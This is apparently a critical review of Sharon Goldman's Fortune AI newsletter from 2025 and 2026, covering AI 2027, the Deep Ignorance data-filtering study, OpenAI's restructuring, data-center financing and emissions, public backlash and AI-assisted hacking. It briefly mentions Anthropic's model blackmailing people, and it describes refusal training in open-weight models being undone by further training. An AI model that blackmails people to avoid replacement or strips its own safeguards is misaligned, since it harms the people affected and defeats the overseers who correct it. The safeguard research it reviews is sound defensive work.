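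Goldman asked Adler about the general criticisms of *AI 2027*. Skeptics thought its timeline was too fast, given limits on hardware, energy and regulation, and doubted that AI could achieve runaway self-improvement. Adler replied that forecasting is hard, but that *AI 2027* was the most thorough attempt anyone had made and the world should be ready in case it came true. This is a fair argument for preparing, though it would apply to many unlikely disasters, and Goldman did not ask how likely he thought this one was. She did remind readers that many researchers would dispute the urgency.

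The AI Futures Project has since moved from forecasting to making recommendations. In July 2026, it proposed that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Leaving dangerous biology out

Adler's controls are meant for models that may already be able to do harm. Goldman's 14 August edition, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), covered an attempt to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. Developers add most safeguards after the main training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so a determined user can often undo this refusal training with few resources.

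O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data instead. The team came from EleutherAI, the research group Leahy cofounded, and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others. They used keywords to flag documents that might be relevant to biological threats, and in some versions a second program checked the flagged documents to keep more of the harmless biology. They then trained several models from scratch, some on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, and compared them.

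The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. The researchers tried to teach the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

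The study has important limits. The researchers used small models and measured harmless stand-in knowledge rather than anyone's ability to make a weapon. A filtered model could still use information it was given, for instance through a search tool. Adding another kind of safeguard partly solved this, but no combination the researchers tested withstood every attack, so they recommended several layers of protection. They also noted that a person who can search for the information directly may gain little from such a model.

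Goldman opened by asking whether prevention could be "as simple as never teaching it how". She explained the use of stand-in knowledge but didn't mention that a filtered model could use information from elsewhere, which is the main reason prevention isn't that simple. She also wrote that nobody had publicly explored the question before, although the paper cites similar studies of smaller models from around the same time.

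Goldman quoted Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director and one of the paper's authors, as saying that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". OpenAI had said that it filtered hazardous biological material from the data for its new open-weight model. But according to the paper, no frontier developer had given precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

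### OpenAI's nonprofit and Washington

Goldman's policy editions that year were mostly about AI companies' growing influence. The 17 April edition, *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025), examined OpenAI's plan to free its business from control by the nonprofit that founded it. The company needed approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and had to finish by the end of the year to receive a $40 billion investment in full. A group of nonprofits and labor organizations had just petitioned Bonta to stop the plan. A week later, OpenAI (2025) named four advisers to its charitable work, including the labor leader Dolores Huerta.

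Goldman thought the timing suggested that the commission "may be only partly about philanthropy". She wondered whether its grants would pay for OpenAI's own products, and wrote that "no matter what" its creation marked the end of an era for the nonprofit. Her suspicion about the timing was reasonable, but her prediction was premature. By 6 May, Oreskovic was covering OpenAI's retreat from the plan in the newsletter. In July the advisers said that the nonprofit should stay in control because the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation to govern alone, according to AP News' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* (2025).

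In June she spent several days in Washington, attending an AI exposition organized by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's policy group and a gala whose sponsors included OpenAI and Meta. Her 5 June edition, *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington* (2025), described "a parallel AI universe" where people talked about beating China but hardly mentioned jobs or copyright. Nobody she heard mentioned Anthropic's blackmailing model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the gala that winning the AI race was not "open for discussion".

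Fortune's headline also described the companies as "joining" Washington, but the essay mostly described them as suppliers, with Anthropic and Meta offering models for national security work. Goldman quoted the AI Now Institute, a research group that accused the companies of using steady government contracts to reduce their own financial risk. She ended by asking whether the two sides were working together "in the public interest—or simply in their own". The companies' influence kept growing, and Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) found that the White House's wish to see them succeed had largely drowned out debate in Washington over how to regulate them, while the states took the lead on safety.

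### The AI Action Plan

The 24 July edition, *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (2025), has better evidence of people moving into government. President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist who still cohosted *All-In*, the podcast that helped host the launch of the administration's AI Action Plan. The headline of Goldman's report from the event, *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), described it as "a surreal fusion of podcast and policy", though she may not have written the headline. The plan proposed loosening environmental rules to speed up construction of AI supercomputers and promoting American AI abroad (Fortune, 2025). It also sought to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws the administration considered burdensome.

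Its defenders, whom Goldman called "accelerationists", argue that faster progress will bring economic growth and scientific breakthroughs, which caution would delay. If superintelligence is coming anyway, they would rather the United States built it than China. They also complain that a small company may struggle to follow so many state laws. Goldman had reported in her April edition that states passed 131 AI laws in a single year, up from 49 in 2023. The argument about China is the most contestable, because it depends on whether safety rules would slow American developers enough for them to lose the lead.

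Goldman presented this case fairly, but she thought the agenda had "almost entirely displaced" both experts on fairness and accountability and researchers worried about human extinction. The plan was less one-sided than that, since it also called for research into how AI models work, government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

She predicted that if these groups ever regained their influence, it would be because "something goes wrong" and the public objects, not because they had won the debate. Plenty did go wrong in 2026, and the administration changed its position a little. Trump signed an order on advanced AI in early June, according to *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), an article on Senator Elizabeth Warren's website. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated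 Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026), but three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

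## Data centers, public opposition and cyberattacks, to June 2026

On 3 July 2025, three weeks before the White House launched its AI Action Plan, Goldman wrote about the consulting firm Accenture's projection that carbon emissions from AI data centers would grow 11-fold by 2030. In *Accenture warns AI’s carbon emissions could surge 11-fold* (2025), she said the firm's advice made sense but admitted to feeling "cynical", because talk of a race against China left little time to think about sustainability. Over the next year she wrote about data centers more often, and her focus moved from emissions to the buildings' financing and the people living nearby.

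### Emissions and the Stargate site

Accenture estimated how many AI chips data centers would install and how heavily they would use them, then added the other energy the buildings need. It combined this with regional data on electricity generation and emissions. It projected that by 2030 AI data centers would use 612 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about as much as Canada, and more than 3 billion cubic meters of water. Goldman gave no starting figure for the emissions, but ITPro's *Big tech’s solution for AI-related carbon emissions could be more AI* gives 68 million tons of carbon dioxide, rising 10.6-fold to 718 million. Those figures seem to come from an earlier Accenture report.

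Goldman wrote in the edition that AI would increase global emissions by 3.4%, while Axios' *New study shows AI emissions path* (2025) gave 3.4% as AI's share of the global total in 2030. Both versions look too high for 612 terawatt-hours of electricity. Even if coal plants generated all of it, they would emit roughly 0.6 billion tons, less than 2% of the nearly 38 billion tons the world's energy use produces each year. Accenture may have counted other emissions as well, or used a different total.

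Emissions also do not have to rise as fast as electricity use. Goldman noted that Google's data centers used more than twice as much electricity in 2024 as in 2020, yet the company reported cutting their energy emissions by 12% in 2024. Accenture's Matthew Robinson told her he hoped the projection would be wrong.

In September, Goldman visited the main site of Stargate, a project by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build giant data centers, in Abilene, Texas. *I met Sam Altman in Texas* (2025), her edition of 25 September, described 800 acres of cable, steel and heavy machinery, where a crew of 6,400 had flattened hills. Altman told her that OpenAI no longer counted chips and instead measured its capacity by the total power they draw, in gigawatts.

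The journalist Alex Heath had just published an internal note in which Altman set a goal of 250 gigawatts by 2033. Goldman called that about a quarter of American generating capacity, though by her own figure of 1,200 gigawatts it is closer to a fifth. She compared the site to Hoover Dam, and 250 gigawatts is about 125 times the dam's capacity. She gave OpenAI's goal for the end of 2025 as 10 gigawatts. In the note, Altman expected only a little over two to be operating by then, so the 10 gigawatts were probably capacity that OpenAI had planned or contracted for.

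Goldman thought that people who expected AI to cure cancer would see the data center construction as a necessary bet, while skeptics would see it as a boondoggle. She worried that the public hardly knew about it, and asked whether the country was "sleepwalking" into an industrial revolution without weighing the costs. Altman agreed that most people did not understand what compute was.

### Who pays for the buildings

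Goldman explained the financing in two pieces that autumn. She wrote *Meta’s $27 billion bet* (2025), dated 31 October, for Term Sheet, Fortune's newsletter on deals. *The ‘loopification’ of AI is making me dizzy* (2025), dated 20 November, is an edition of *Eye on AI* and has both its label and its greeting.

The October piece is about Hyperion, Meta's data center in northeast Louisiana. Meta set up a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, which owns 80% of the project to Meta's 20%. The venture borrowed $27 billion by selling bonds, more than $3 billion of them to BlackRock. Meta runs the data center and leases it from the venture, so its rent should repay the lenders. The arrangement keeps all of the debt off Meta's balance sheet.

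The rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+ because Meta was backing the project, but they paid 6.58%, which Goldman noted was closer to the yield on junk bonds. Investors evidently saw more risk, or more novelty, in the bonds than the rating reflected. Her main source was Sean McDevitt of Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that had advised Meta on the deal. He compared it to a mortgage, which lets a family buy a bigger house than it could with cash. The comparison leaves out critics' concern that Meta doesn't openly count the borrowing among its debts, as a family does with a mortgage.

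Goldman also quoted a Global Data Center Hub analysis comparing such deals to the "dark fiber" of the 1990s, when telecom companies borrowed to lay cable that then sat unused. Meta nonetheless kept expanding its plans. According to a Fortune (2026) article on Hyperion's expansion, President Trump had put the eventual cost at $50 billion.

"Loopification" was Goldman's word for deals in which AI companies invest in their own customers. The latest example, announced two days before the edition, involved Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. It works like this:

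1. Microsoft and Nvidia invest about $15 billion in Anthropic, according to Global Finance's *The Circle Game*.
2. Anthropic commits $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud services, a figure from Semafor's *Anthropic agreement with Nvidia and Microsoft raises AI ‘circularity’ concerns* (2025).
3. Anthropic's models run on Nvidia chips, so some of that money reaches Nvidia.
4. The deal values Anthropic at $350 billion, and its investors can record a gain if the valuation rises again.

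The investment covers at most half of what Anthropic has promised to spend, and the rest must come from its customers or other investors. But some of Microsoft's cloud revenue would be money Microsoft had supplied, which makes it harder to judge how much outside demand there is.

Goldman raised that problem, along with heavy debt and the concentration of power in a few companies. She acknowledged that startups like OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have come this far without these arrangements, but said she did not know how long they could last. Quartz cited a warning from Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley that circular deals can inflate demand and valuations without creating economic value. A year later the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November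 2026).

### Is $700 billion a year a bubble?

By the spring of 2026 the four biggest hyperscalers, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, were spending more than $130 billion a quarter. Goldman's edition of 30 April, *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (2026), put their capital spending for the year at about $700 billion. The figure covers data centers and other infrastructure, not all of it for AI. Estimates had been rising since February, when Fortune (2026) reported plans for $630 billion. Soon after Goldman's edition, Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) cited forecasts for 2027.

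| Year of spending | Earlier estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | just over $200 billion |
| 2025 | $320 billion (July 2025) | about $410 billion |
| 2026 | more than $630 billion (February 2026) | about $700 billion (April 2026) |
| 2027 | | more than $1 trillion (forecast, May 2026) |

Goldman reported that some investors feared an overbuild, in which companies add capacity faster than customers need it. She also cited her colleague Shawn Tully's point that AI hardware loses value quickly. A data center full of aging chips has only a few years to earn back its cost. Investors were divided, and Meta's shares fell sharply after that week's earnings reports while Alphabet's rose. The edition also linked to a Fortune story whose headline attributed half of Google's and Amazon's "blowout AI profits" to their stakes in Anthropic.

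The best evidence against a bubble is that AI companies could not get enough computing power. Judging by the headline of her 9 April edition, Goldman wrote that even Nvidia's own researchers were short of chips. Anthropic's chief executive said the company had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at an annual rate of 80-fold in early 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

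Whether there is a bubble depends on whether buyers will eventually pay enough to cover the cost of what companies have built, and a shortage today doesn't settle that. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic on track for more than $40 billion in yearly revenue, a remarkable sum for a young company but less than 6% of what the hyperscalers planned to spend, although the hyperscalers also earn money from many other customers. Goldman concluded only that there was "no clear view of the summit". At the end of June, Fortune ran Estrada's *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure* (2026).

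### Silicon Valley and the public

The public awareness that Goldman had wanted in September soon came, but much of it was hostile. In her edition of 23 December, *Silicon Valley’s tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (2025), she argued that people in the industry blamed the hostility on skeptics' failure to notice how fast AI was improving. Her example was a post by an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who praised AI as a "computer friend that never takes the day off".

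Goldman agreed that AI was impressive, but she thought a tireless digital mind might sound threatening to someone worried about a job or the rent. Companies kept trying to impress the public, she wrote, when people wanted to know about jobs, costs and who would benefit. Without answers, skepticism was "a rational response". She predicted a growing social and political backlash in 2026.

A single post by a pseudonymous researcher is weak evidence of what a whole industry thinks. Goldman's other source, the venture capitalist Sebastian Caliri, was telling his colleagues that the country had turned against them, so some insiders understood the problem. Her description of the public is easier to support. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which the share of Generation Z who felt excited about AI had fallen from 36%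 to 22%, and the share who felt angry had risen from 22% to 31%. Use was growing at the same time. Goldman's November edition had included a trade group's finding that 77% of AI users had a favorable impression of the technology. People who choose to use a product are more likely to approve of it, so the two surveys are compatible.

### Real grievances and conspiracy theories

Goldman returned to the data center backlash on 7 May, in *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to rent computing power from Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Musk's xAI had built and SpaceX now owned. Axios reported that the deal covered all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. Goldman thought the shortage of compute explained why Anthropic, known for its emphasis on safety, would turn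 to Musk, who had said the company "hates Western civilization".

The deal gives some support to both sides of the bubble argument. Musk's company had built Colossus 1 for Grok, which had not filled it, according to Fortune, so the company had overbuilt. But Anthropic rented the entire building, which suggests that the industry as a whole was still short of computing capacity. Anthropic also accepted an unusual risk. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) quotes Musk as reserving the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and Willison presumes there that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm.

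By then Goldman had visited five communities with large data center projects, in Texas, Arizona, Louisiana and Michigan, for a series of Fortune features. She wrote that residents worried about secrecy, the loss of land, electricity and water use, environmental damage, and whether they had any say, and she considered these grievances legitimate. In Facebook groups opposed to data centers, she also found posts describing the buildings as military bases or tools for "population control". One post alleged that Nvidia was hiding small data centers outside new homes to "implant" people. She treated Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s warnings about electromagnetic radiation more cautiously, as claims that mainstream scientific bodies consider unproven.

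The distinction is useful because a company can otherwise use the wildest post in a group to dismiss a question about the water supply. Goldman wrote that the theories had "begun to drown out" the real complaints in some of the groups she followed. She did not count the posts, and a few Facebook groups are weak evidence about opponents in general.

She blamed a "trust vacuum" created by secretive planning, technical language and rushed schedules, and urged companies and policymakers to explain themselves better and involve communities. That might reduce the rumors, but her Michigan reporting suggests it would not be enough. The board of Saline Township had voted against a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, the township settled within weeks, and construction began less than two months after the vote. Residents had understood the project well enough to oppose it, and a better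 explanation would not have kept their board's decision in force.

In *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that* (2026), dated 14 May, Goldman interviewed Sasha Luccioni, who had just founded the Sustainable AI Group with Boris Gamazaychikov to advise businesses that buy AI. Luccioni argued that many companies do not need the largest models. A small model built for one task, such as searching internal documents, uses far less energy and can sometimes run on a company's own computers. She expected suppliers to respond if enough customers asked for such models or for data centers powered by renewable energy.

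Luccioni also explained why the argument over water is confusing. Some cooling systems evaporate water and must keep replacing it. Others recirculate water but need more electricity to cool it, so a company that promises to save water may be using more power.

Accenture's *Powering Sustainable AI* had also recommended choosing models of the right size, and spending had risen sharply since. Luccioni admitted that efficiency alone may not be enough while total demand keeps growing. Her approach could reduce emissions if buyers care about them, but it offers less to people who object to living next to a data center, even a solar-powered one.

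### The midterms and the industry's reply

The November 2026 midterm elections mostly supported Goldman's prediction of a political backlash. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses and on electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. According to a Fortune headline that month, one town "defied election trends" by voting in favor of data centers.

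But the backlash had limits. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the Democrats' wide victories in Congress are poor evidence of anger about AI. Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did badly and those favoring safety did well, as one would expect if Goldman was right that the industry had misjudged the public.

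The industry and its supporters reply that data centers bring jobs, taxes and an advantage over China. Goldman's Stargate edition included an estimate from IMPLAN, an economic modeling firm, that $364 billion of spending by the four hyperscalers in 2025 would support 2.7 million jobs and generate $923 billion of economic output. Output is a generous measure because it counts the same materials again each time one company sells them to another. IMPLAN's estimate of the contribution to GDP, which avoids this double counting, was $469 billion, or about $1.29 for every dollar spent. By late 2026 the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Most construction jobs end when the building is finished.

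Taxes may matter more to a small county in the long run. A data center full of expensive equipment can generate a lot of property tax, though the amount the county receives depends on the exemptions officials offered to attract the project.

Goldman reported the argument about China more often than any other. In her July 2025 edition, Zuckerberg warned that the United States would be at "a significant disadvantage" unless it made it easier to build data centers and produce energy. Caliri answered that people "do not care about competition with China" when they cannot afford a house. Zuckerberg could be right about China and Caliri about voters, because the whole country would benefit while people living near the data centers would bear the noise and truck traffic. Beating China does not lower those residents' electricity bills, but companies could narrow the gap by paying more of the local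 costs.

### Are defenders falling behind?

Goldman described cybersecurity as one of her "ongoing fixations". Her edition of 29 January 2026, *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, reported on a study by two security companies, Wiz and Irregular. The companies gave AI agents hacking challenges modeled on real attacks, and the agents solved nine out of ten. The AI cost less than $50, while paying human researchers to find the flaws would typically cost close to $100,000.

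Those were controlled tests with clear targets. In more realistic conditions, the agents did worse and the cost doubled. The higher cost hardly matters, because $100 is still about a thousandth of what a human would cost. The drop in performance does matter, because a failed attack does no damage. Wiz and Irregular also sell security, so they benefit when companies are worried. Goldman mentioned the weaker results but thought the larger conclusion still held. She wrote that most companies were defending themselves as if every serious attack required "expensive, human labor".

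In April Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding software flaws, to give defenders time to strengthen their systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos reveals a growing security gap* (2026), Goldman's edition of 14 April, says in its full headline that AI finds flaws "far faster than companies can patch them". On 23 April, in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (2026), she reported from a meeting of security practitioners and standards experts just outside the capital. According to AllMind's summary, no fixed set of defenses was reliable against every attack, and standards bodies wanted companies to keep updating their safeguards and to test their own systems by attacking them.

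Later events support much of what Goldman wrote. In May, Google reported that AI was reducing the cost of hacking and the skill it requires, according to PYMNTS's *The End of the Artisanal Hack*. Nolan's *AI is supercharging cyberattacks* (2026) appeared five days after Goldman's last edition, with a headline saying that most companies "aren’t ready". In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026).

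AI also helps defenders. According to GovConWire, selected organizations used a version of Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their software. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that attackers would eventually get many of the same tools, but that defenders could stay ahead "long enough to matter". An opinion piece in SC Media added that automated attackers would look first for long-known weaknesses, such as missing software updates, so the usual precautions mattered more than ever. The British agency agreed that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The problem is therefore more manageable than Goldman's headlines imply, except for companies that still neglect basic security.

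Her claim about patching has the clearest numbers behind it. Anthropic's public record of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck put the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4% and found that it had barely changed, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). But because the number of recorded flaws doubled, a steady share still means that attackers exploit about twice as many.
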